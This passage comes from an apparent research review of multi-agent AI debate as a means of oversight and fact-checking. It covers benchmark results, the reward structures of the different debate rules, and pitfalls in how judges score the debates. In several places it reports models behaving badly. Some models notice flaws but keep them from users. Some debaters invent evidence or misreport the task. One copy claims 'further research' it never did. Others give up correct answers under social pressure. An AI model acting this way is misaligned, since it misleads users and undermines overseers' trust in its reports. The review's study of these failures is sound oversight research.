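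Of the six topics in this study, clarity is the closest to framing, so the result goes against the idea that AI critics are especially likely to raise framing objections. Factual accuracy is not one of the topics, so an objection to a false statement would probably fall under "technical quality", together with objections to the reasoning. The prompt also named the six topics and asked the models to use them, which limited their choice.

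In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) divided reviews from ICLR 2025 into separate criticisms and questions and classified each one. Human reviewers paid more attention to how a paper presented its scientific contribution and how the authors could improve it. AI reviews contained more explanation, made more connections between parts of a paper and set out their arguments more explicitly. This partly supports the claim that models favour reasoning, but again not the claim about framing. The "factual" category covers missing information and points of detail, so a request for the size of a dataset would count as factual even if every statement in the paper were true.

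### Flaws that nobody asks about

Some tests measure whether a model will point out a problem in a request without being asked to look for one. These tests resemble debate less than paper reviewing does, because the model's task is to help a user, not to criticise. But debaters also start with a question, and if it rests on a false assumption, one of them has to object without being asked.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, books, news, local businesses and sports products. In one, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue has no information about type size. A model that recommends a book anyway has to invent the missing fact. The 11 models tested noticed the flaw 51.5% of the time on average. Two older Llama models scored 19% and 23%, while the other nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet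 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 54% and 60%. When a model noticed that something was wrong, it usually identified the cause correctly.

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed questions based on images. One question asked about a structure at the base of the skull, but the attached image was a geometric diagram. On average, the models pointed out the flaw 33.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 40% of the questions and GPT-5.1 for 32%. A model got no credit for working around a flaw without mentioning it, so these figures measure what models told the user and not everything they noticed.

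Models that write out their reasoning before answering often identified the flaw while reasoning but did not mention it in their answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the models prioritized complying with the request.

These benchmarks test for other flaws besides false statements. Many of the requests are ambiguous, lack necessary information or ask for something impossible, so the scores don't measure how often a model would challenge a false date in a question. They do suggest that models often work with the assumptions they are given.

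### Why facts go unchallenged

The debate over the film quotation probably deadlocked because remembered facts are hard to dispute. That can't be the whole explanation, because Alharbi's reviewers could check every planted error using the paper and still missed most of them, and Pecher's debaters could have settled Mistral Large's identity by rereading the log.

How hard the relevant evidence is to find may matter as much as whether it is there. Alharbi's reviewers did best on errors they could detect within a single sentence. Chen and colleagues found that models noticed flawed requests more reliably when the accompanying data contained more of the relevant information in a structured form, while simply adding more data helped less. A long debate makes contradictions harder to find because each round adds text that a critic must search. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that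 models were 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that the authors had already admitted. These criticisms are the easiest to find because they are already in the paper.

Prompts also affect what critics raise. The clearest evidence is Alharbi's experiment, in which the same models found almost twice as many errors in the same papers when the prompt included one more sentence. A prompt can also direct attention away from facts. Giovannelli and Kent's system offers challengers 27 kinds of attack, most of which concern definitions, inferences, confidence or ethics.

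Instructions do not fully determine what critics attack, however. Yang and colleagues used a second prompt to focus models on the concerns of expert reviewers. This narrowed some of the differences from human reviews, but mostly the models produced even more of the explicit argument and cross-connection that was already common in their reviews. Giovannelli and Kent's debaters also used much the same mix of attacks when the judge scored only ethics. The judge left 73% of those exchanges unresolved because most had no ethical content.

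Training may have taught models to withhold objections in some situations, which would explain why models in the image tests detected flaws but didn't mention them. It would also fit the overall scores in *MMPCBench*, where models from the same developer scored within 10 points of one another regardless of size, while scores for different families could differ by more than 30. Debate makes objections part of the task, so a critic has less incentive to withhold them than an assistant does, although the rules for winning or agreeing can restore that incentive.

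Debaters may also leave a fact unchallenged because they both accept it. Two models that disagree about free will can agree about what the brain studies found and argue only about how to interpret them. Accepting common ground is often sensible, since a debate that questioned every premise would never reach its subject, but it becomes a problem when the shared premise is false. The "Doe et al." exchange shows how a debater can accept a source simply by asking about its details. Transcripts alone can't distinguish this explanation from ignorance, because a critic that can't tell whether a study exists will behave much like one that believes it does.

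Critics in a group may check facts less thoroughly than a single critic would if each relies on the others to do it, although none of the experiments above measured this. In Pecher's debates, each critic wrote without seeing the others' critiques from that round, so none could skip a fact because it had read another critic's objection to it. The group had more influence on the revisions, where a wrong majority often led a model to abandon a correct answer.

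The strongest evidence against a general preference for attacking reasoning over facts comes from critics given a list of things to check. Song's critics found factual errors more often than any other type, but they still missed about half of them, so asking for factual errors does not guarantee a thorough check. The studies support a narrower claim, that critics often fail to check facts unless asked, more because checking takes effort and knowledge than because they prefer to attack reasoning. The evidence that critics favor framing objections is weaker still, since AI reviewers complained about clarity less than human reviewers did.

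### Counting a correction as an error

Experiments on this question can score critics incorrectly. Suppose a critic writes, "The answer gives 1938, but Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928." The critic repeats the false date to correct it, but a judge that flags every statement incompatible with the facts may count that date as the critic's error.

Rodrigues (2026) documents a case of this in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* and withdraws a conclusion from an earlier version of the study. Three AI agents, a planner, a booking agent and an adviser, planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. In one arrangement the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent read everything its teammates wrote. GPT-4o-mini then checked their output against six facts about the trip.

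For agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of facts that an output contradicted rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them. It looked as if the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates. Rodrigues then had three other AI judges relabel the saved outputs. This time the judges distinguished a wrong value that an agent asserted as its own from one that it attributed to somebody else. If M is the rate at which outputs mention wrong values, A the rate at which they assert them and T the rate at which they attribute them to another source, then

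M = A + T

and a change in M is the sum of the changes in the other two. On the new labels, the effect of sharing messages was

+0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

The agents mentioned wrong values much more often but asserted them slightly less often, a drop that could be due to chance. In 49 of the 50 outputs where a teammate had been exposed to the wrong destination, the agent attributed that destination to another agent or source. In the remaining output, it gave the right destination.

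The correction is also uncertain. Only ten trials used full message sharing, and no human has yet checked the labels. With agents built on Llama 3.3, 2 of 40 teammate outputs did use the wrong destination. In later trials with Claude agents, the rate of asserted errors fell if both judges had to agree on an error and rose slightly if one judge was enough.

The same mistake could reverse the result of a debate experiment. If a new prompt led critics to dispute twice as many false statements, their messages would contain more false values, and this kind of judge would report that the prompt had made the debate less accurate. Scoring only the corrected answer avoids the problem but hides which objections the critics raised. To keep that information, a judge has to record who asserts each value and who only repeats it.

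Rodrigues' trials also show agents noticing a factual conflict under favourable conditions. The teammates had the right destination in their own instructions, and their prompt included an instruction to flag discrepancies, so they didn't have to remember the destination or decide on their own to check it.

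## How the rules of the debate reward or discourage factual checking

A critic that recognises "1938" as the wrong year may still leave it alone if its instructions set some other goal, such as winning over a judge or reaching agreement. In collaborative debate, each debater tries instead to supply true information that the other has left out. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, compared it with competitive and consensus-seeking debate on tasks where models had to spot errors in another model's answers. They have since revised the paper, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*

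The table gives their definition of a debater's reward under each set of rules, and what it implies for Fleming's date.

| Rules | Debater's reward | When correcting "1938" raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | The chance that the judge picks the debater's own answer | When the correction helps the debater's side |
| Consensus-seeking | The chance that both debaters give the same answer | When the other debater is likely to accept it |
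| Collaborative | The information a message gives the judge about the right answer, beyond what the judge already has | Whenever the date bears on the answer |

Whether the rules reward checking facts also depends on the question being debated. If the debaters argue over whether penicillin was available in the First World War, no set of rules rewards correcting the date, because the conclusion is the same either way. If they argue over whether the sentence contains an error, the date decides the debate, and competitive rules give one debater a strong reason to raise it and the other a reason to explain it away. In Chen and colleagues' error-detection experiments, debaters argued over whether an answer contained an error, so one side in each competitive debate had something to gain from finding one.

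### The test set

Kamoi, Das and colleagues built ReaLMistake, the test set that Chen and colleagues used, in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024). It contains 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and any errors in them are ones the models made on their own. Fourteen academics and graduate students labelled the answers, and a second person verified each label. A checker reads the task and the answer and gives a single verdict, "error" or "no error".

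The answers come from three tasks. In one, the models had to write a mathematical word problem that met a list of requirements and then solve it. In fact verification, they had to check every part of a claim against supplied passages. In answerability classification, they had to answer a factual question or explain that it could not be answered. Kamoi and colleagues made many of these questions unanswerable by having GPT-4 insert a false number, noun or description. The models received no documents to check the questions against.

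The fact verification task mainly tests for errors in using the supplied evidence. GPT-4 misread or ignored that evidence in 45% of its answers and made a reasoning error in 26%, with some answers containing both. A critic can find either kind of error by rereading the passages. The answerability task depends much more on remembered facts, and 41% of GPT-4's answers to it contained a knowledge error.

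Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, as checkers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 flagged only 6.8% of the faulty fact-verification answers that GPT-4 had written, while human experts flagged 95.5%. It never flagged a sound answer. Stronger models tended to raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Asking a model to detect errors, instead of asking whether the answer was valid, raised recall by 17 percentage points on average, but made little difference for strong models. Neither a majority vote over five attempts nor a vote among different models helped.

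### The most that two models could gain

When two models disagree about whether an answer contains an error, one of them must be right. A perfect judge would therefore give a wrong verdict only when both models were wrong. Chen and colleagues used this to calculate the most that a pair could gain:

possible reduction = 1 − (cases where both are wrong / cases where the better model is wrong)

Across the pairs examined, perfect pooling would have removed between 18% and 77% of the wrong verdicts. The share was generally larger for pairs of models from different companies than for pairs from the same family.

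This calculation counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Two checkers that tossed coins would each be wrong half the time and both be wrong a quarter of the time, so perfect pooling would remove 50% of the wrong verdicts. No judge could achieve that gain, because neither checker would have a reason for its verdict. The range from 18% to 77% shows how often the models made mistakes on different answers, but not how often the model with the right verdict could have explained it.

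### What a judge can learn from a debate

Chen and colleagues explain the effect of the rules with a model of an ideal judge. Let Y be 1 if an answer contains an error and 0 if it does not, and let π be the share of answers that contain one. The judge first reads the debaters' initial explanations, X<sub>0</sub>, and then their messages, m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub>. It adds up the evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error:

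log-odds = log(π / (1 − π)) + log(P(X<sub>0</sub> | Y = 1) / P(X<sub>0</sub> | Y = 0)) + l<sub>A</sub> + l<sub>B</sub>

Each message contributes according to how much more likely the debater would be to send it if there were an error:

l<sub>A</sub> = log(P(m<sub>A</sub> | Y = 1, X<sub>0</sub>) / P(m<sub>A</sub> | Y = 0, X<sub>0</sub>))

Suppose that after the initial explanations the judge puts the probability of an error at 50%, which is a log-odds of 0. Debater A then writes that the supplied article dates the discovery to 1928. If A is nine times as likely to write this when the answer is wrong as when it is right, the message adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds, and the judge's probability of an error rises to 90%. If A would write the same thing whatever the article contained, the ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 50%.

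Adding l<sub>A</sub> and l<sub>B</sub> treats the two messages as independent evidence. If both debaters learned the same false date in training, a judge that adds the two terms counts one mistake twice.

In competitive debate, the ideal judge provably does no better than it would without the debate. The judge can always ignore the transcript, so debate can't make it worse. If the debaters are skilled enough to argue equally well for a true or a false answer, their messages carry no information about whether an answer is true, so debate can't make the judge better either. Chen and colleagues compare this with "cheap talk" in economics, where a false message is as easy to send as a true one. Such games can reach an equilibrium in which the messages are meaningless and nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

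In the model of consensus-seeking debate, the judge receives only what both debaters accept. Discarding part of a transcript can't add information about Y, so the judge does no better than with the whole transcript and may do worse. If one debater remembers 1928 and the other is unsure, the judge doesn't receive the date, even though it was the most useful information either debater had.

Collaborative debaters earn their reward by informing the judge, who sees everything they write, including their disagreements. If V is the ideal judge's error rate under each set of rules, then

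V<sub>collaborative</sub> ≤ V<sub>consensus</sub> ≤ V<sub>competitive</sub> = the error rate without debate

### How much of the ranking is built in

Part of this ranking follows from the definitions. A game can have several equilibria, and Chen and colleagues use the worst one for competitive debate and the best one for the other two.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. Two events each happened in either 1928 or 1929, with equal chances, and the debaters dispute whether they happened in the same year. Debater A knows only when one event happened, and debater B knows only when the other did. Both name a year at the same moment, and the judge decides that the years are the same if the answers match. A wants a match but doesn't know what B will write, so it has a 50% chance of getting one whether it lies or not. B wants a mismatch and has the same chance. Since neither gains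 by lying, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and under it the judge is always right. Naming years at random is also an equilibrium, but it gives the judge no information. The definition of competitive debate counts only the random answers, even though a second model should help most in cases like this one, where each model knows something the other doesn't.

Consensus-seeking debate has useless equilibria too. Both debaters could answer "no error" every time, which would guarantee agreement but give the judge no information. Consensus-seeking debate would rank the same as competitive debate if it were also judged by its worst case.

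The proof for competitive debate also assumes that debaters can send any message, regardless of what is true. This fits arguments over remembered facts reasonably well, since "it was 1938" is as easy to write as "it was 1928", but it fits less well when the judge has the article and can look up a quotation. Irving and colleagues' original case for competitive debate depends on the debate reaching a statement that the judge can check, and the proof leaves out such statements.

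Chen and colleagues claim that collaborative debate strictly lowers the error rate whenever the messages carry any information. This is too strong, because information lowers the error rate only if it changes a verdict. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that an answer is sound. A debate might raise this to 95% two-thirds of the time and lower it to 80% otherwise. The messages carry information, but the judge accepts the answer either way and is still wrong 10% of the time.

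The largest gap is between the theory, which assumes debaters are rewarded for the information they give, and the experiments, in which no model was trained that way. Chen and colleagues described the goal in a prompt and suggest training for it as future work. A prompt can change what a model writes, but it does not guarantee that the model will include a fact that hurts its side.

### Results with the evidence supplied

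The drop under competitive rules was largest when GPT-4o-mini, which also acted as judge, debated DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The table gives results for GPT-4's fact-verification answers, with scores out of 100. The last two columns give the whole numbers that reproduce the published F1 and F2 scores. These numbers fit a set with 85 faulty answers, but ReaLMistake has 88, so a few answers are probably missing.

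| Checker | F1 | F2 | Faulty answers flagged (of 85) | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 75.8 | 82.8 | 75 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 79.8 | 80.6 | 69 | 19 |
| Competitive debate | 28.6 | 21.8 | 16 | 11 |
| Collaborative debate | 76.8 | 83.9 | 76 | 37 |
| Random choice when the two disagree | 79.6 | 83.9 | 74 | 27 |

Consensus-seeking debate had an F2 of about 85, and human experts reached 95.

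Competitive debate missed 69 of the 85 faulty answers. Of the answers it flagged, 59% were faulty, no better than picking answers at random from this set. Collaborative debate avoided this failure but did barely better than GPT-4o-mini alone, finding one more faulty answer and raising one fewer false alarm. Tossing a coin whenever the two models disagreed gave the same F2 and a better F1.

Alone, the two models flagged 75 and 69 of the 85 faulty answers, so at least 59 must have been flagged by both (75 + 69 − 85). When they debated, they found only 16. The debate must therefore have overturned at least 43 correct verdicts that the models shared, unless their starting verdicts differed from the ones they gave alone. Chen and colleagues attribute such collapses to debating skill, because a strong debater can win for the wrong side against a weaker one, but these two models had little to disagree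 about.

In the published procedure for collaborative debate, the models debate only when they disagree, and a shared verdict stands. Competitive debate evidently had no such rule, so some of collaboration's advantage may come from leaving agreed verdicts alone. The collaborative runs may not always have followed the procedure, though. In a test with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, Chen and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so the copies should nearly always have agreed and collaborative debate should have scored about the same as one copy alone. It scored 78.9 on fact verification, compared with 82.8 for one copy and 66.7 for competitive debate between the copies.

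Collaborative debate seems to do better when Llama 3.1 70B is paired with GPT-4o-mini and Llama acts as judge. Its F2 was 89.0, compared with 85.2 for Llama alone, 82.4 for competitive debate and 79.4 for consensus-seeking debate. These scores imply that collaborative debate flagged 84 of the 85 faulty answers and 48 of about 52 sound ones, while Llama alone flagged 78 faulty answers and 40 sound ones. Collaborative debate therefore found six more faulty answers but raised eight more false alarms. Its F2 was still higher because F2 gives more weight to finding faulty answers than to avoiding false alarms.

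ReaLMistake favours checkers that object to everything. In the full set, 62.9% of GPT-4's fact-verification answers contain an error. A program that always answered "error" would have a precision of 62.9% and a recall of 100%:

F2 = 5 × 0.629 × 1 / (4 × 0.629 + 1) = 0.894

That is about as high as the best debate score above, and the program would not have to read the answers. A checker that flags nearly every correct answer would be useless on ordinary text, where errors are rarer.

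Collaborative debate had a higher F2 than competitive debate on fact verification in all eight pairings that Chen and colleagues first reported. In seven of them, it also beat the better of the two models working alone, by 0.3 to 3.8 points. The exception paired QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with the much weaker Mistral 7B. Collaborative debate scored 76.7 there, while Mistral alone scored 83.3. The theory also ranks consensus-seeking debate between the other two forms, but that order did not hold in every pairing. Consensus-seeking debate scored higher than collaborative debate when GPT-4o-mini faced DeepSeek-R1, and lower than competitive debate when Llama 3.1 faced GPT-4o-mini.

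The main figures in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* have also changed. The first version reported a 19% advantage for collaborative over competitive debate. The conference abstract reports gains of up to 10 percentage points over earlier debate methods.

### Results on remembered facts

Answerability tests factual knowledge more directly. Competitive debate did even worse here, while collaborative debate had its clearest success. The table shows the counts for GPT-4's 140 answers (87 faulty and 53 sound), recovered by the same method. GPT-4o-mini judged every debate.

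| Checker | F2 | Faulty answers flagged (of 87) | Sound answers flagged (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 74.7 | 68 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 70.0 | 62 | 33 |
| Competitive debate with Llama 3.1 | 42.9 | 34 | 14 |
| Collaborative debate with Llama 3.1 | 83.3 | 78 | 42 |
| Competitive debate with DeepSeek-R1 | 13.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Collaborative debate with DeepSeek-R1 | 71.8 | 63 | 28 |

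Working with Llama, GPT-4o-mini found ten more faulty answers and raised only three more false alarms. Flagging more answers at random would have added about six faulty answers for every four sound ones. This suggests that one model sometimes supplied a fact or noticed a false detail in a question that the other had missed. But the debate flagged 42 of the 53 sound answers, so a person relying on it would have had to recheck almost every answer.

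With DeepSeek-R1 as its partner, GPT-4o-mini found five fewer faulty answers than it had alone but raised 11 fewer false alarms, so its F2 score fell and its precision rose. Which partner was more useful depends on whether a missed error is worse than a false alarm, which the rules of the debate do not specify.

A debate can reach the correct verdict without finding the real mistake. Kamoi and colleagues read a sample of models' explanations for their verdicts and found that open models often reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. Chen and colleagues checked this on the mathematical task, using debates between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Collaborative debate identified 44% of wrongly formatted numbers, and competitive debate identified 38%. For content missing from the problem, the figures were 29% and 0%. Collaborative debate identified no more than 58% of the errors that human annotators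 had listed in any category. Nobody seems to have published the same breakdown for fact verification or answerability.

### Invented evidence and checked quotations

Chen and colleagues found that debaters in the competitive transcripts misreported the task, made overconfident claims and steered the argument towards side issues. In one mathematical example, a debater dismissed the cost of a scooter as "unnecessary", although the problem was supposed to include it. In another claim, a debater called an answer "fundamentally flawed". Chen and colleagues count misreadings of the requirements as fake evidence, along with inventions, so this category does not show how often debaters make up facts about the world. Overconfident claims also persisted in collaborative debates, which they attribute to models expressing high confidence in claims that they cannot verify.

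The collaborative prompt contains several measures against these faults. Each debater must put quotations from the supplied text between special markers, and a program marks a quotation as verified if its exact words appear in the text. The judge is instructed not to trust unverified quotations.

Exact matching catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. If an article reads "it is a myth that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938", a debater could quote the last five words and get them verified. A quoted misprint would also pass, but an accurate paraphrase would count as unverified. For remembered facts there is usually no text to match, because a question with a false detail doesn't include the correct one.

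Debaters must also name a possible weakness in their own argument and state how confident they are. Chen and colleagues tested these measures by removing them one after another, with Llama 3.1 as judge and GPT-4o-mini as the other debater. The table gives F2 scores for collaborative debate.

| Prompt | Fact verification | Answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 89.0 | 79.7 |
| Without checked quotations | 88.3 | 80.5 |
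| Also without stated confidence | 86.7 | 82.1 |
| Also without self-criticism | 84.1 | 82.8 |

Removing the quotation check lowered the fact verification score by less than one point, although the check should have mattered most on that task. Removing all three measures lowered the score by five points, which left collaborative debate slightly below Llama alone (85.2). On answerability, where the debaters had no documents to quote, each removal improved the score.

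With Llama as judge, the stripped-down version averaged an F2 of 85.6 over all three tasks, about 5 points more than competitive debate with the same judge (80.2). Chen and colleagues conclude that the collaborative structure itself accounts for most of the advantage, but they base this on a 28-point difference from competitive debate's score when GPT-4o-mini was the judge (57.3).

Some of the remaining advantage may come from other instructions in the prompt. The prompt sets a cooperative goal but assigns each debater an answer to defend. It then instructs the debater to run two to four decisive checks against both sides, looking for problems such as a broken requirement, a logical contradiction or a "factual mismatch". Alharbi's reviewers found almost twice as many errors after one added sentence instructed them to verify claims. Testing a competitive prompt with the same checks would show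 how much the goal matters, but Chen and colleagues do not report doing so.

Collaborative debate also uses more tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. On fact verification with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, its transcripts averaged about 13,300 tokens, compared with 11,500 for competitive debate and 6,600 for consensus-seeking debate. The difference between collaborative and competitive debate is too small to explain much, but a user could run two consensus-seeking debates with the tokens used by one collaborative debate.

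### Other comparisons of the rules

A larger comparison supports the finding that competition does worst. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested several debate methods on nine models and 13 sets of questions. On every model, Du and colleagues' consensus-seeking method had a higher average than a competitive method in which a debater has to oppose whatever the other argues. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's percentage of correct answers on text questions, including the result of a simple vote over five separate answers.

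| Questions | Single answer | Vote over five answers | Consensus-seeking debate | Competitive debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.2 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 60.6 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 55.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.4 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven text sets | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 |

Voting achieved most of the gain without exchanging arguments. On MMLU, the set where recalling facts matters most, neither voting nor debate did better than a single answer. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with other models. With Qwen2.5-14B, for example, consensus-seeking debate added 4.4 points on MATH and 1.0 on MMLU. Mixing models did not help much, since mixed groups usually scored between the best and worst single-model groups.

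Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the debaters had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, at least one debater had given the right answer, but a wrong one was selected at the end.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested newer models with a method closer to collaborative debate. It used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In competitive debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the alternative, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then chose an answer. The table gives averages over both judges and both pairs of models (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet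 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking).

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Competitive debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.6% |

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, competitive debate did no better than picking between the two answers at random, and worse than letting the judge read each model's case separately. Collaborative resolution did better, but not as well as always trusting the stronger model. Collaboration's advantage over competitive debate ranged from 4 points for GPT-4o and Claude to 21 for GLM and Kimi. On the hardest questions, from a test named Humanity's Last Exam, separate advice from GPT-4o and Claude beat both kinds of discussion by more than 12 points. The questions demanded reasoning as well as knowledge, so the results do not isolate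 factual checking.

The ranking may also depend on the judge. When Jiang and colleagues used stronger judges, competitive debate led by about three points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also supports competitive debate, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 judged no more accurately after a debate than after one-sided advice. The newest debaters in Chen's and Jiang's experiments date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the strongest models of late 2026. More capable models might follow a collaborative prompt more faithfully, but they might argue more convincingly for a false answer under competitive rules.

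Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on a wrong answer. These traps were common even though the models had a collaborative goal. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the two models ended up agreeing on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted their answer 605 times. On more than a third of the questions, that answer was wrong even though one of the models had started with the right one.

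## What happens to an answer after an objection

After an objection, the model that wrote the answer may replace a wrong date with the right one, or give up a right date because the critic sounded confident. Jiang and colleagues' debaters often gave up right answers in this way, even though they were instructed to find the source of the disagreement. A debate improves an answer only if the model corrects more errors than it introduces.

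### Facts that drop out of a biography

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* reports an early test of debate on facts. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write bullet-point biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists. Three copies of the model each wrote a biography, read the other two and wrote a new version. To score the biographies, the researchers collected facts about each person from Wikipedia and asked ChatGPT whether the biography was consistent with each fact. A single copy scored 66.0%, a copy that revised its own draft scored 68.3%, and debate scored 73.8%. When humans checked 100 of ChatGPT's verdicts, they found 93 correct.

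Part of the gain seems to come from omission. The copies tended to disagree about facts that the model was unsure of, and they left many of these out of the later version. It is hard to tell how much this raised the score, because ChatGPT could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and Du and colleagues do not make clear how they counted "uncertain". For example, a biography might agree with six facts on the list, contradict three and omit one. If the score ignores omitted facts, it is 6/9, or 67%, and deleting two of the false statements raises it to 6/7, or 86%, without adding a true one. If omitted facts count as failures, the score is 60% both before and after the deletion.

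Deleting disputed facts leaves a shorter biography with fewer falsehoods, which a reader may well prefer. It also removes true facts that only one copy included, and it keeps false ones that all the copies share. The deletions show that the copies disagreed, not that any of them detected an error, and a program could have found the same disagreements by comparing three separate drafts.

In the example that Du and colleagues print, one copy of the model credited the computer scientist David S. Johnson with the 2013 Turing Award, which went to Leslie Lamport. Another copy listed the Knuth Prize, which Johnson did win. After reading that draft, the first copy added the Knuth Prize and kept the Turing Award.

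In a second example, one copy gave Spain as the birthplace of Tomás Lozano-Pérez and another gave Cuba. The first copy switched to Cuba, which is correct, citing "further research" that it had no means of doing. Du and colleagues note that the copies always settled on one version of an uncertain fact, but not always the right one.

When the researchers asked the copies how confident they were, the copies reported high confidence in all their answers. But in debate, they quickly changed uncertain answers. It was very hard to talk a copy out of an answer that many others had also given. Du and colleagues suggest that ease of persuasion could serve as a measure of confidence. It would not measure accuracy, because a model may be very hard to talk out of a common misconception.

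Training on human preferences seems to make models give in more readily. After debates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, copies of a small Llama model agreed 100% of the time with this training and 74% without it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 63% and 51%.

### When objections do more good than harm

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, derive a condition for when debate improves an answer. Suppose the author gets each item right with probability p, the critic judges each item correctly with probability c, and the author fixes a correctly flagged error with probability f. The debate repairs an item if the author was wrong, the critic noticed and the author then found the right answer, which has probability (1 − p) × c × f. It spoils an item if the author was right and the critic objected anyway, which has probability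 p × (1 − c). Debate therefore helps when

(1 − p) × c × f > p × (1 − c)

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × (1 − c) gives the form that Parmar and colleagues use to explain the result, in which the critic's odds of judging correctly, multiplied by f, must exceed the author's odds of being right:

f × c / (1 − c) > p / (1 − p)

Take an author that is right 80% of the time and fixes half of the errors that the critic correctly flags. With a critic that is also right 80% of the time, the change in accuracy is

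0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08

so the debate costs 8 percentage points. With a critic that is right 95% of the time, it is

0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.095 − 0.04 = +0.055

and the debate gains 5.5 points. The break-even point lies at c = p / (p + f × (1 − p)), which gives the following minimum accuracies for the critic.

| Author's accuracy | All flagged errors fixed (f = 1) | Half fixed (f = 0.5) | One in five fixed (f = 0.2) |
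|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The more accurate the author is, the more accurate the critic must be, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that an objection could spoil. A critic that is only as accurate as the author will correct no more answers than it spoils. A second copy of the same model is therefore useful only if it can check answers more reliably than it can produce them. This is possible for facts, since the models that Davidson and colleagues studied could often recognise a fact that they could not supply.

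Parmar and colleagues also state the condition as c > p, but this is correct only when f is 1. They put f at about 1 when the author only has to withdraw a false alarm, 0.5 when an error has one obvious correction, and 0.2 for open-ended writing. For a remembered fact, f depends heavily on what the critic writes. A critic that writes "It was 1928" supplies the correction, but if it writes only "that date looks wrong", the author has to rely on the same memory that produced the wrong date.

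The condition also assumes that the author accepts mistaken objections as readily as valid ones. Parmar and colleagues include an acceptance rate, but it multiplies both sides, so it changes the size of the effect and not its direction. An author that can tell valid objections from mistaken ones could reverse the direction. In the first section's invented example, the critic made 30 valid objections and 45 mistaken ones, so accepting all of them would have left the answer with 15 fewer true statements. The author accepted most of the valid objections and few of the mistaken ones, so the answer gained 15 true statements instead.

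### Errors in tables

Parmar and colleagues tested debate on data cleaning (finding and correcting mistakes in tables). The author model proposed an answer, and a critic compared it with the data and accepted each part, rejected it or asked for a revision, for up to three rounds. The table gives the results for Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Task | Measure | Alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty cells in a table | F1 | 0.191 | 0.465 |
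| Repair the faulty cells | F1 | 0.206 | 0.467 |
| Write a series of cleaning steps | Share of steps that name an existing column | 0.871 | 0.855 |
| Supply a missing value | Accuracy | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| Describe a table in a single answer | Accuracy | 0.920 | 0.770 |

On the task of finding faulty cells, debate did better on 80 of 100 tables and worse on 11. Precision rose from 0.279 to 0.685, and recall rose from 0.172 to 0.441. Parmar and colleagues credit the critic with removing false alarms, which can raise precision but not recall. The debate must also have led the author to find errors it had missed.

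The size of the gain is less certain. In a later series of tests, Claude scored 0.301 alone, and the same kind of critic added 18.5 points instead of 27.4. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 gained between 7 and 8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose 31 points, from 0.078 to 0.388, largely because its answers alone had scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables when a program could not read their format. With stricter formatting instructions and no debate, Gemini scored 0.374, only 1.4 points lower than with debate.

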